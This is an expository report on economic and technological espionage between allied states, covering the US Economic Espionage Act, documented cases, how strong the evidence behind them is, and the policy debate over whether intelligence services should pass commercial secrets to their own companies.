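# Economic and technological espionage between allied states

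## What economic espionage between allies is and how it comes to light

Economic espionage between allies occurs when a state secretly acquires commercial or technical secrets from the companies or government of a friendly state. It differs from spying between enemies and from the theft of secrets by one company from another, which is ordinary crime. The practice is decades old. In *Economic Espionage*, his testimony to the US Senate as director of the FBI, Freeh (1996) counted 23 countries engaged in economic espionage against the United States. He said that they included longtime allies, some of which could spy more easily than traditional adversaries because they already had extensive legitimate access.

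### Terms

In this report, an ally is a treaty ally or a close security partner. Counting only treaty allies would exclude a good part of the record, including cases between the United States and Israel, which have no mutual defence treaty.

Economic intelligence is information about foreign economies, firms or contracts that a government collects for its own decisions. The vast majority of it comes from open sources rather than spying, according to *Operations Security*, a US government handbook from 1996. Economic espionage is a state's covert acquisition of commercial or technical secrets to benefit itself or its companies. Industrial espionage is one company's theft of another's secrets without state involvement.

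Official usage is less consistent than this. The National Counterintelligence Center (2000), which coordinated American counterintelligence (the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies), conceded that there were "no agreed upon definitions". It used "industrial espionage" for acts by a foreign government, or by a foreign company with a government's direct help. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service uses the phrase for one private company spying on another, which it does not investigate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Industrial Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) applies it to both, and to angry former employees who take information on a diskette. An American figure for "industrial espionage" from the 1990s may therefore cover acts by governments, companies, individuals or all three.

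### One message, several readers

Suppose a port authority in a third country wants to buy a radar system for about 400 million euros. Two firms remain in the final round, one from country A and one from its ally, country B. B's signals intelligence service intercepts an email from the A firm's sales director to her head office. She writes that the firm can go down to 385 million if the port presses, and that a port official has asked for a "consulting fee".

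If the email goes to B's foreign ministry, which wants to know how corrupt the port's government is before it signs an aid agreement, this is economic intelligence. If somebody reads the price out to the B firm's bid team, which then offers 380 million, it is economic espionage. Nothing about the interception differs. (Had the B firm simply paid a hacker for the email, with no help from its government, it would be industrial espionage.)

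Some awkward cases fall in between. B's export credit agency might read the email and offer the port a loan just cheap enough to close the gap, so that the B firm wins without seeing the message. Or B's ambassador might complain about the bribe and get the tender rerun. Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, the American signals service, writes in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* that the American rule depends on the recipient and the purpose. On his account, agencies may steal commercial secrets for policymakers, and may collect on foreign firms that pay bribes, so long as the aim is not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

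In *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an article from the early 1990s on the CIA's website, Burton draws the line in much the same place but makes an exception for defence contractors. If a contractor already has the order and the intelligence only improves the weapon, he counts sharing it as a national security matter. This report's definition makes no such exception, because a foreign design that saves an arms maker years of research is a commercial gain even if it also serves national security.

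Proof that an intelligence service intercepted a company's traffic does not prove that it passed the information to a competitor. The handover is a separate event and is usually harder to detect.

### The Economic Espionage Act

The best-known legal definition comes from the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two federal offences concerning trade secrets. A trade secret is business, technical or scientific information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that has value because others do not have it.

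Section 1831 covers economic espionage proper. Under *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, and that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. For a charge of attempt or conspiracy, the information need not have been a trade secret if the defendant reasonably believed it was. A "foreign instrumentality" can be a company, if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. Some national champions, the companies that governments support as their main competitors in strategic industries, would qualify.

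Section 1832, which covers theft of trade secrets, does not require a foreign state's involvement. The prosecution must show that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

Congress has since raised the fines. The Congressional Record's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) lists the original penalties, and the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* lists the current ones. The Congressional Research Service (2014) gives the $250,000 maximum fine for individuals under section 1832.

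| Maximum penalty | Section 1831 | Section 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, prison | 15 years | 10 years |
| Individual, fine | $5 million ($500,000 in 1996) | $250,000 |
| Organisation, fine | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater ($10 million in 1996) | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater ($5 million in 1996) |

The "value" in the bottom row includes the research costs that the thief avoided, which for an expensive technology could dwarf the fixed sums.

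The Act fits the radar example badly. It applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime took place in the United States, so it does not cover B's service working from its own territory. Section 1831 applies whether the secret goes to a ministry or a bid team. The House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), commenting on the committee's own version of the bill, explains that "benefit" was meant to cover reputational, strategic and tactical gains as well as economic ones. Section 1833 exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies. A foreign agent who steals a bid price in Chicago for his trade ministry therefore risks fifteen years in prison for doing what American agencies, according to Baker, consider legitimate when they do it abroad.

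Congress acted because existing laws often failed to cover the theft of information. Prosecutors had relied mainly on a 1930s statute about stolen "goods, wares, or merchandise", and in 1991 a federal appeals court held that the goods had to be physical. The fraud statutes required the use of mail, wire, radio or television. It was also unclear whether a theft had occurred at all when the owner still had the original file. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes an information broker who paid employees of an American company for its bid on a large construction project and passed the material to two foreign firms. American prosecutors declined the case, but a British investigation into the same project led to prison sentences for two other brokers.

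The threat figures behind the bill deserve more caution. The FBI's caseload had doubled from 400 to 800 in a year, though an open case is only a suspicion. Senator Arlen Specter, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate that losses exceeded $100 billion, and the House committee cited a security industry association's survey that put potential losses at $63 billion a year. Freeh, who strongly supported the law, admitted that nobody in government had systematically evaluated the costs and that private estimates rested on small, unrepresentative samples.

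When Clinton (1996) signed the Economic Espionage Act on 11 October, he said it would protect all businesses operating in the United States, "foreign and domestic alike". A company from an allied country that has an American laboratory can be protected by the Act as well as prosecuted under it.

### How services collect

The classic source is a recruited employee, often a junior one. According to *Operations Security*, secretaries, technicians and computer operators have frequently proved better collectors than senior staff, because they see a great deal and resent their pay. Some sources are recruited before they have a job. Freeh described two people whom a foreign service recruited just before they left to study in the United States. Both later worked for American firms, and each spied for the service for 20 years.

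A government can intercept a company's communications without help from anyone inside the company. This was easier in the 1990s for some governments because they owned the telephone networks that visiting executives used. Breaking into a company's computers also requires no insider, and it can obtain information that was never transmitted. American counterintelligence officials believed in the mid-1990s that interception, computer intrusion and weak encryption accounted for most of the commercial information that American companies lost.

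Joint programmes and official visits are the espionage route most specific to allies, since adversaries are not given this kind of access. Governments that share the cost of a weapon routinely ask to post a liaison officer at the contractor's site. The handbook alleges that several allied nations have given that job to intelligence officers with orders to collect whatever they could.

An intelligence service can also collect through a partner, a foreign service with which it shares collection or results. It sends the partner a list of selectors (search terms such as phone numbers or email addresses), and the partner runs them against the traffic it intercepts. The partner may then be spying on its own neighbours without having chosen any of the targets. This problem is central to the German and Danish cases.

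### Grading the evidence

Claims about these operations range from guilty pleas to gossip. Five grades, strongest first, keep them apart:

1. A court record or an official admission. A conviction establishes what a person did, though it may leave open who sent him. An admission has to come from the government that did the spying. An accusation by the victim's government is only an official's word until a court or an inquiry has tested it.
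2. A finding by a parliament or a public auditor. Somebody has weighed evidence and signed the result, often without being able to publish what it rests on.
3. A leaked document. If genuine, it shows what a service wrote down for its own use. It seldom shows what became of the information afterwards.
4. A named former official. He was in a position to know and has put his reputation behind the claim, but he may also have a grudge or a book to sell.
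5. An anonymous claim in the press.

The grade belongs to the individual claim, and a claim keeps the grade of its origin however official the paper on which it later appears. The GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, is a good test. It describes the collection efforts of five allies, which it calls Countries A to E, and relies throughout on what American intelligence agencies had reported. That is grade two, and second-hand. A copy on the website of the Federation of American Scientists has a note at the top that identifies the first four as Israel, France, Germany and Japan, and labels the identification "RUMINT", spy slang for rumour. People who cite the testimony as a finding against those four countries have joined a grade-two claim to a grade-five one. (The GAO's *Economic Espionage* of 1992, a different document with the same main title,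 had named France and Israel openly as collectors. That makes the guess about A and B more plausible without confirming it.)

*Operations Security* has the same weakness in its footnotes. It states flatly that the services of Japan, Germany, France, South Korea and Israel collect American commercial secrets, but many of its references lead to trade newsletters, conference speeches and *Friendly Spies*, a 1993 book by the journalist Peter Schweizer. In 1996, Specter had an article by Schweizer reprinted in the Congressional Record. The handbook rightly calls much of the press evidence "anecdotal and repetitive".

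### What stays out of sight

A successful operation leaves no public trace. Outsiders learn of this espionage only through failures, leaks and the occasional inquiry, so the known cases are a poor sample of all operations.

Victims have reasons to keep quiet, since news of a theft can hurt their share price and unsettle customers. A *U.S. News & World Report* article, reprinted in the Congressional Record, cites a government survey in which 42 percent of responding companies said they never reported suspected incidents. Governments keep quiet too. According to the same article, Washington scolds its allies in private to avoid a political backlash. Few cases reach court. The FBI had 800 investigations open, while the Congressional Budget Office expected the new law to produce about 50 cases in six years.

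The number of known cases is a poor measure of how common the practice is. A country with open courts, an active parliament and archives that leak will look worse than one without them, and a country that has never been caught may simply be good at hiding its spying. Known cases also overrepresent the methods that are easiest to detect. A liaison officer carrying a box of documents is easier to catch than a cable tap, which can go unnoticed for years.

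Which cases become known also depends on official attention. American agencies wrote freely about spying by allies in the 1990s, when the Cold War was over and the agencies were looking for new work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Economic Espionage*, a recent overview, is about "America's adversaries" and leaves allies out. A change in American priorities would explain this difference just as well as a change in allied behaviour.

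Espionage can also be overcounted, because tallies of "suspicious" contacts include a lot that is not espionage. In the National Counterintelligence Center's figures for 1999, companies and individuals accounted for 58 percent of the suspicious activity that defence firms reported, government-sponsored collectors for 22 percent, and government-affiliated institutes for the rest. The most common method was a request for information, often by email.

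### Where the views part

Given this record, informed people disagree about fairly basic questions, including whether allies steal for their firms at all, or mainly for their governments and arsenals. Freeh quoted an unnamed former head of a foreign intelligence service as saying that his state had for decades used its secret services "to procure information for its own firms". It is unclear how far this holds for other countries.

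Baker thinks partnership restrains spying within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because its members depend on each other too heavily for mutual spying to be practical. He sees little restraint outside the alliance. A written promise might restrain states where partnership does not, and Burton proposed a treaty in which each signatory would renounce spying on the others for commercial gain. Some three decades later, Baker considers the Group of 20's 2015 pledge against commercial cyberespionage to have no practical effect.

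A promise is worth more if breaking it has consequences for the state that is caught. Burton feared retaliation and escalating rivalry, while the *U.S. News* article found that countries behind such thefts had little to lose. Another concern is onward diversion, in which a state passes acquired technology to a third country against the originator's wishes. The GAO reported that Country A sold or traded what it collected. It was also concerned about Country E, because although the agencies had no sign that E's intelligence service was targeting American industry, they expected that technology reaching E would probably move on to countries to which the United States would not sell.

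The newest question is whether any of this applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and these are unusually portable. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, whereas someone who steals a radar drawing still needs a factory to build the radar.

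## The view that friendly intelligence services threaten companies

In the mid-1990s, American counterintelligence officials made the fullest public case that allies endanger companies. Their argument starts with the access allies have. Friendly countries and their companies have, openly and with the US government's permission, posted an officer to an American weapons plant and bought the firm that makes a bomber's flight controls, neither of which an adversary could do.

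In May 1996, Freeh also told a House subcommittee that some allies can "easily internalize" advanced technology and use it to compete with American firms. A country with a chip industry, for example, can use a stolen chip-making process to make chips and sell them to the victim's customers, while a country without one would have little use for it.

The best measure of the access itself is GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), an audit of American defence contractors with foreign owners. In August 1994, 54 such contractors, with owners from 12 countries, held 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. The auditors looked closely at 14 companies, whose work included software for choosing targets and aircraft routes in a nuclear war, and flight controls for the B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter.

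The Pentagon tried to keep the foreign owners away from the secrets by putting approved American citizens on the companies' boards and restricting visits. In several cases GAO nevertheless found hundreds of visits by the owners' staff. The companies' records of these meetings mostly listed the participants and the name of the programme but gave no detail of what they had discussed. Most of the board members left a company security officer to supervise visits. The Pentagon replied, correctly, that the access was lawful, but this did not settle whether the visits put secrets at risk. GAO documented the opportunity for theft in great detail but no actual theft, and it did not try to find out whether any owner had obtained a secret.

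Freeh did cite thefts, though not all of them involve a state. Ronald Hoffman, a rocket scientist, sold missile-defence software to four foreign companies between 1986 and 1990, but Freeh's account does not connect those companies to a government. In another case, an American manufacturer licensed data on a military vehicle to a foreign carmaker. A second foreign firm won the contract and soon exhibited a near copy, but Freeh conceded that there was no explicit proof of how it got the design. In his best example, which is part of the record of Israeli espionage, guards caught three foreign air force officers taking boxes of documents out of a camera maker's plant near Chicago.

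### Countries with letters for names

The GAO's audit also contained the profiles of five allies, Countries A to E, that the GAO repeated in its testimony of 28 February 1996. The auditors interviewed officials and read documents from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The profiles draw on briefings and reports from 1993 and a classified interagency report from 1994, and several of the examples date from the late 1980s, so they describe the situation a few years before 1996.

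| Country | Who collects | Why | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intelligence agencies | To build up its arms industry, and to sell or trade the results | Several citizens stole technology for making artillery gun tubes |
| B | An intelligence agency, aggressively since the 1960s | To make its own arms, which it can afford only by exporting them | The agency recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms |
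| C | An intelligence agency, less actively than B's | Better weapons and more exports | The agency helped a firm obtain technology for work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme |
| D | Private companies, which pass much of what they learn to the government | Commercial advantage | Electronics firms collected information on American semiconductor rivals |
| E | No sign of espionage by its intelligence service | Interest in "semi-overt" economic collection | The service planned to send more senior officers to Washington |

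The profile of Country B fits the theory best. It describes a government agency, a method (recruiting employees at overseas offices, where American security is presumably weaker) and a beneficiary, a struggling company that also owned an American firm with classified Pentagon contracts. Even this profile says only that the agents "apparently were stealing" technical information.

The profile of Country A is longer but weaker as evidence. Of the eight examples the GAO relayed, only two describe a completed act without qualification. The other six use words such as "allegedly", "suspected", "investigated" and "targeted". One of the two is the gun-tube theft. In the other, Country A's scientific intelligence organisation paid an American government employee for classified military documents, and took nothing from any company. That case still fell within the 1994 interagency report's definition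 of economic espionage, which covered classified government data as well as commercial secrets.

According to the profile of Country A, investigators looked into citizens who had allegedly passed "advanced aerospace design technology to unauthorized scientists and researchers". The same words appear in the profile of Country D. Perhaps one investigation had suspects from both countries, two investigations were similar, or someone pasted a sentence into the wrong place. Because the profiles give no names, dates or companies, a reader cannot tell how many cases there are.

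Country D raises a different difficulty because it had no official foreign intelligence service. Firms collected information for their own purposes, and the government received some of what they found. Some of this collection is industrial espionage, and some may be ordinary market research. The GAO had testified in 1992 that it was hard to tell whether a government was behind a given theft, yet in the same testimony it credited Soviet, French and Israeli intelligence agencies with saving their countries billions of dollars and many years of research.

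### The CIA names six governments

The GAO's testimony had identified countries only by letter. Ten weeks later, on 10 May 1996, the CIA named governments when it answered a written question from the Senate Intelligence Committee about how it distinguished economic espionage from aggressive but legitimate information gathering. The agency said that its Counterintelligence Center counted as economic espionage only clandestine efforts, directed or orchestrated by a government, to collect American economic secrets or proprietary information. It believed that about half a dozen governments had done this extensively, and it listed France, Israel, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. In the CIA's view, Japan and a number of other countries also collected economic information, but mostly by legal means, such as seeking open material or hiring well-placed consultants.

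Freeh had given the House subcommittee his figure of 23 countries the day before. He was counting the home countries of individuals and organisations whose alleged spying the FBI was investigating, while the CIA was counting governments that it believed to be serious offenders. Freeh also included the hiring of well-connected consultants, often former senior officials, among the methods of economic espionage. The CIA treated much the same practice as mostly legal, which is part of the reason Japan stayed off its list.

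Of all these documents, the CIA's answer is the most useful on allies. It comes from a named agency, gives a definition, and includes some countries while excluding others. But it is still an accusation by the victim's side, and it cites no cases. According to J., a Jewish community newspaper in California, the CIA had never before named these countries in the public record, and its spokesman would not discuss why it had done so. An Israeli embassy spokesman said that Israel was not involved in any espionage "either within or against the United States" and called it "a very old story". This sweeping denial is hard to believe because an Israeli agent, the US Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard, had been caught in 1985, although an arrest eleven years earlier does not show that the spying had continued.

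Much flimsier material also went out on official letterhead. In the winter of 1995–96, a memorandum from the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors' security, was circulating among defence companies. Its "counterintelligence profile" of Israel attributed Israeli success partly to "strong ethnic ties" in the United States. The Pentagon cancelled and disowned the memorandum after the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, protested.

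The preamble had described many of America's "military friends", including France, Italy, Israel, Japan, Germany and Britain, as economic or industrial threats. Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Pentagon whether it had documented incidents for the five countries other than Israel. Assistant Secretary of Defense Emmett Paige replied on 27 February 1996 that a defence contractor had written the passage, and that the profile's incidents concerned Israel alone. The profile drew on newspapers and popular books about intelligence. The contractor's claim was therefore the basis for listing Britain and Italy, which the CIA did not name in May 1996.

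### Annual reports without names

In 1994, Congress passed a law requiring the president to report every year on industrial espionage by foreign governments, including how many governments were involved and which ones. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1995) drew on more than a dozen agencies, including the FBI and the Customs Service. It separated espionage and other illicit collection from lawful methods such as mergers, licensing agreements and reading trade journals. According to the report, the lawful methods produced "a considerable portion" of the technology and economic information that foreign competitors obtained.

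The government did not publish the list of countries. A classified version accompanied the 1995 report, and in 1996 the National Counterintelligence Center put the names in a classified annex and reported no significant change in the threat. So the public reports do not show whether allies became more or less important during the 1990s.

In its 1997 report, the National Counterintelligence Center described a move from clandestine and illegal collection towards open and legal collection, and said that foreign intelligence services were part of it. This complicates the argument that allies threaten companies because their access makes theft easier. The same access also makes theft less necessary, since a service that can learn what it wants by attending a conference or arranging a licensing deal has less reason to risk recruiting a spy.

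The agencies stood to gain if the threat appeared large. The FBI began moving counterintelligence resources towards economic security in 1992 and opened a dedicated programme in 1994, the year the National Counterintelligence Center was founded. At the hearing of February 1996, a senator asked Freeh what the FBI would do differently under the proposed espionage law, and he answered that it would first assign more resources to these cases. This incentive does not make the agencies' claims false. The Center even published a finding, on legal collection, that gave little support to the case for a bigger budget.

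The tallies of suspicious contacts are a more serious weakness. They do not measure losses, and they depend on how alert companies are. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the FBI briefed almost 20,000 companies on the foreign threat in fiscal years 1993 and 1994. Newly briefed employees will report more suspicious contacts even if spying has not increased.

By October 2001 the Center's successor, the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (later known as ONCIX), had taken over the series. The office's *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage 2001* (2001) described continued efforts by "foreign governments, corporations, and individuals". Congress later required reports only every two years.

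By 2011 the focus had shifted to computer intrusion. That year's report, *Foreign Spies Stealing US Economic Secrets in Cyberspace*, concentrated on China and Russia. It also said briefly, without naming countries, that some allies exploited their broad access to American institutions, mainly by drawing information out of people. The 2018 report, *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace*, focused on China, Russia and Iran, and briefly noted that countries with closer ties to the United States had also used cyber espionage to obtain American technology.

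Coverage of allies had thus shrunk to a sentence or two. The scale of Chinese hacking explains much of the change. The choice of subject probably explains some of the rest, because a report about hacking will contain little about countries that spy mainly through people. Diplomacy may also have played a part, though allies were named just as reluctantly in the public reports of the 1990s.

### The first indictment

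The first people American prosecutors charged under section 1831, the economic espionage offence, were accused of helping an ally. In May 2001 a federal grand jury in Cleveland indicted two Japanese scientists, Takashi Okamoto and Hiroaki Serizawa. Okamoto had studied Alzheimer's disease at the Cleveland Clinic. Prosecutors alleged that in 1999 he took DNA and cell-line samples from his laboratory, stored some with Serizawa in Kansas, and then carried them to Japan, where he had a job waiting at RIKEN, a research institute funded largely by the Japanese government.

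The espionage charge required proof that the defendants intended to benefit RIKEN or knew they would, and that RIKEN was an arm of the Japanese state. Prosecutors never had the chance to prove either point at trial. Serizawa pleaded guilty in 2002 to making false statements to investigators and received probation. The United States asked Japan to extradite Okamoto, but the Tokyo High Court refused in 2004 because it found insufficient grounds to suspect he had intended to benefit the institute.

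The case doesn't fit the counterintelligence view well. Nobody alleged that a Japanese intelligence service had sent Okamoto, and a scientist who takes his samples to his next job may be thinking mainly of his own career. But the case does show how an ally can frustrate a prosecution without acting improperly. The main defendant went home to Japan, and a court there applied the law to the evidence.

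### Israel's threat level in 2026

The view returned to the news in June 2026, though the reporting had little to do with companies. *Pentagon sees growing espionage threat from Israel amid Iran talks*, a New York Times article by Barnes and Schmitt, reported that the DIA and other military intelligence offices had raised Israel's counterintelligence threat rating from "high" to "critical", the top level. Unnamed current and former American officials said that no other ally was rated as high. South Korea came closest, with a rating of "high" in certain situations.

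The officials described several incidents. American defence personnel in Israel had found software secretly installed on their phones to tap their communications. In 2021, security staff caught Israeli military intelligence officers planting listening devices at the DIA's headquarters, and in 2025 officers of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, tried to plant one in a Secret Service vehicle. Separate intelligence reports raised concerns about eavesdropping on Steve Witkoff, President Trump's chief negotiator with Iran, and on Elbridge Colby and Michael DiMino, two senior policy officials at the Pentagon.

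NBC News gave a similar account, relayed in Arab News' *Pentagon raises threat of Israeli spying to 'critical'* (2026), in which the DIA described Israel's *ability* to conduct human espionage and technical collection as "critical". Such a rating measures capability at least in part, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a matching rise in the number of operations.

A White House official, also anonymous, told Barnes and Schmitt that the story was false, and an Israeli embassy spokesman said that Israel does not spy on American officials or entities. The DIA's report has not been published, so the account remains an anonymous claim in the press, the weakest grade of evidence, even though two large news organisations obtained it. The sources may also have had a motive for leaking it. In DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026), the German intelligence specialist Erich Schmidt-Eenboom argued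 that the American government had approved the leak and that it gave Trump a way to press Israel to stop its bombing. The only evidence he offered was the timing.

Even if the account is accurate in every detail, none of the reported incidents involved a company or a technology. The people under surveillance were negotiators, policymakers and soldiers, and the officials who spoke to Barnes and Schmitt thought that Israel wanted to learn Trump's strategy and his shifting positions in the talks with Iran. A government fighting a war alongside a partner that wants to end it has an urgent reason to eavesdrop on that partner's negotiators, but this does not give it a reason to seek the designs of the partner's manufacturers.

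## Whether a state should spy for its own companies

An intelligence service that obtains a foreign manufacturer's designs has to decide who may see them. France and the United States have taken opposite positions. In the 1990s, two former heads of the French foreign intelligence service openly defended helping French companies. Former American officials openly admitted that they had spied on European allies, but said the results went to the government and never to a company. Since 2025, two former American intelligence officials have argued that their country should drop this restriction.

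### The state as entrepreneur

Pierre Marion, who ran the French service in the early 1980s, argued that France and the United States were allies in defence but competitors in business, so the alliance gave American companies no protection. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) that Marion also acknowledged that President François Mitterrand had expressly ordered the service to steal the secrets of American technology companies.

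Marion's premise is correct, but his conclusion does not follow. Two French carmakers also compete, but nobody thinks this entitles either to burgle the other. He also needed to show that a government owes foreign companies less than it owes its own. Many people would accept this, but a government that does has little ground to complain when an ally steals from its companies in return.

Claude Silberzahn, who headed the same service, the DGSE, from 1989 to 1993, gave a different justification on German television. Karacs (1996), in *France spied on commercial rivals*, quotes him as saying that the French state makes the laws but "is also an entrepreneur", with state-owned and semi-public companies. For decades, he said, it had regulated the market while using its intelligence service "to furnish its commercial companies". He said a secret service should look into matters such as the award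 of major contracts abroad.

State ownership weakens the distinction between a government and a company in the radar example. If country B's government owns the B firm, the ministry that reads the intercepted email and the bid team that wants it have the same owner. The argument is strongest for a wholly owned company and weakens each time the state sells shares. In a semi-public company, private shareholders collect part of the gain, and in a consortium such as Airbus, the British, German and Spanish partners would share in whatever the French service supplied.

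Silberzahn added that "all secret services of the big democracies undertake economic espionage", but he was defending his own service and refused to give details. He and Marion are good witnesses about France, since each is a named former chief describing a policy he helped run.

### Spying on allies for the government

James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence who had left office five years earlier, defended the American position in March 2000. The European Parliament was then discussing a report by the British journalist Duncan Campbell on American interception of communications, and the State Department asked Woolsey to take questions from foreign reporters. In the transcript of that briefing, *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*, Woolsey (2000) gave three reasons for spying on foreign companies, including those of friendly countries.

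One reason was sanctions. The US government wanted to know whether Iraq was smuggling oil and how Serbia did its banking, and companies from allied countries might be helping. Another reason was dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Supercomputers that predict the weather can also help design weapons of mass destruction, and some ingredients of fertilisers and medicines can be used to make them. The main reason, he said, was bribery.

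Ten days later he made the same case more bluntly in the Wall Street Journal. "We have spied on you because you bribe," Woolsey (2000) told his "continental European friends" in *Why We Spy on Our Allies*. He thought that state interference had left European firms with products that were often more expensive or less advanced than American ones, and that the firms paid bribes to make up for it. He complained that several European countries still let companies deduct bribes from their taxes.

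At the briefing, Woolsey also said that when American intelligence agencies found a bribe, they told the State Department. An ambassador or a more senior official then told the government awarding the contract that Washington knew. That government typically either awarded the contract on merit or split it between the bidders. An American company that won all or part of the work did not know why, because nobody had told it about the bribe.

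Under the American rule, the company does not receive the secret but can still profit from it. Woolsey argues that the intervention only removes a rival's unfair advantage. This is reasonable if the bribe was real, but it would be more convincing if the agencies looked just as hard for bribery in contests without an American bidder. Outsiders cannot check whether they do. *Echelon Debate Heats Up* (Poulsen, 2000) reports that Campbell conceded part of Woolsey's case but maintained that the National Security Agency's spying benefited American executives.

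Woolsey relied heavily on the Aspin–Brown Commission, which had reviewed American intelligence in 1996. According to the commission, about 95 percent of American economic intelligence came from open sources, and the agencies were "not tasked to engage in 'industrial espionage'" for American companies. The commission strongly endorsed this policy, reasoning that intelligence agencies exist to support the government and not the private sector. Its account is better evidence than a former director's word because it came from a formal inquiry. But "tasked" refers to the agencies' orders, and an agency looking for evidence of bribery may come across a valuable design it was not told to find.

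A Canadian reporter asked Woolsey what happened to such finds. He answered that the agencies were short of analysts and would not waste one on technology they could not give to anybody. When a Brazilian reporter pressed him, he conceded that the government might at times have used commercial information for its own purposes, such as in a trade dispute. He ruled out giving it to the American company concerned, but admitted he could not absolutely guarantee that nothing had ever leaked.

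Woolsey's argument was partly practical. "Most European technology just isn't worth our stealing," he wrote in 2000. If this was true, it was a good reason for Europeans not to worry at the time, but it doesn't protect them in any field where they later move ahead. Baker notes the same weakness in the argument that the United States should support a ban because it has the most secrets to lose. As other countries catch up, the ban benefits the United States less every year.

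### What the written bans allow

In January 2014 President Obama put the policy into Presidential Policy Directive 28, on signals intelligence, which ruled out spying to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". President Biden's Executive Order 14086, of October 2022, uses almost the same words to prohibit collecting "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" for that purpose.

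Only the second ban is still in force. The first was in section 1 of the directive, which Biden revoked on the day he signed the order. His memorandum, the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), kept only sections 3 and 6 and a classified annex. The surviving parts mainly set out a procedure by which senior officials weigh the value of signals intelligence against the risks of collecting it.

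Several signs suggest that the order itself still stands. *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examines how the agencies were applying it. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that in November 2026 American and European officials expressed confidence in the EU–US agreement on transfers of personal data, which relies on the order's safeguards. Cohen also described the prohibition as existing when he called in October 2026 for the government to lift it.

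The ban depends on the purpose of the spying, so it still allows much spying on companies. The table applies the ban's wording to some typical cases, using what Baker and Woolsey report about American practice.

| What an American agency does with intercepted information | Does the ban allow it? |
|---|---|
| Reports a foreign chipmaker's plans to the president | Yes, because the reader is a policymaker |
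| Helps American officials to prepare for a trade dispute | Probably, because the government is the user, even if companies gain |
| Tells a foreign government that a bidder has bribed its officials | Yes, even if an American bidder then wins |
| Traces a company's sales to a country under sanctions | Yes |
| Warns an American company about hackers in its network | Yes, because the purpose is protection |
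| Gives a foreign design to an American arms maker to improve a weapon | Unclear, because the benefit is both military and commercial |
| Gives a rival's price to an American bidder | No |

The order also covers only signals intelligence. If a CIA officer recruits an engineer at a foreign company, the order's ban does not apply, and any restraint has to come from the general policy that the 1996 commission endorsed.

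Any president can revoke an executive order. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) also lets the president add to its list of legitimate objectives, and keep an addition secret if publishing it would put national security at risk. The order lists prohibited objectives separately, so a secret addition would not obviously cancel the ban. Still, an ally cannot be sure that the published order contains all the rules.

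Baker thinks a president could delete the ban without endangering the data agreement. He reads European law as requiring the United States to define its purposes for collecting personal data, but not to ban commercial spying, and the EU did not ask for a ban. He suspects the Biden administration included the ban to make things harder for a future president with different views.

### The American case for dropping the ban

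American officials considered using intelligence to help the country's companies long before the written bans. According to Cohen, the Nixon administration considered it in the early 1970s, when Japanese carmakers began to threaten American ones, but the president's intelligence advisory board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, raised it again inside the agency but found that his officers did not regard helping business as part of national security.

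Turner returned to the subject in 1991, when he was out of office and the Cold War was ending. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, he asked why a country that now considered economic strength as important as military power should have qualms about stealing economic secrets. The comparison fails when the government has to pass the secret on. It can give a stolen tank design to its own army, but a stolen car design is of little use to anyone except carmakers, which compete with one another.

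China has made Turner's question more pressing. Baker argues that the United States has already copied much of China's industrial policy, including subsidies and trade protection for strategic industries, but not its commercial espionage. In a survey he cites, half of the recorded Chinese operations against the United States sought commercial secrets and only 30 percent sought military technology. He sees no sign that American restraint has persuaded anyone to stop. His claim that no other country has sworn off commercial espionage is true only if, as he believes, the 2015 pledges by China and the G20 are meaningless.

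Cohen also writes that during much of the Cold War, most innovation that mattered for national security took place under government auspices, so a stolen secret was useful to the government itself. Private companies now make most of the advances in fields such as AI, semiconductors and quantum science. He concludes that intelligence agencies should collect foreign companies' secrets and pass them to the American firms that can use them. He wants strict rules to protect competition and to stop politicians from using the arrangement for partisan or personal ends.

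Cohen thinks the Trump administration appeared to move in this direction in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told a Washington conference on 8 September that competition with China called for different intelligence targets, since much of the relevant information was in the private sector. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a stronger account, in which Ellis treated information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies as intelligence for the CIA. It adds that the New York Times called his remarks "rare".

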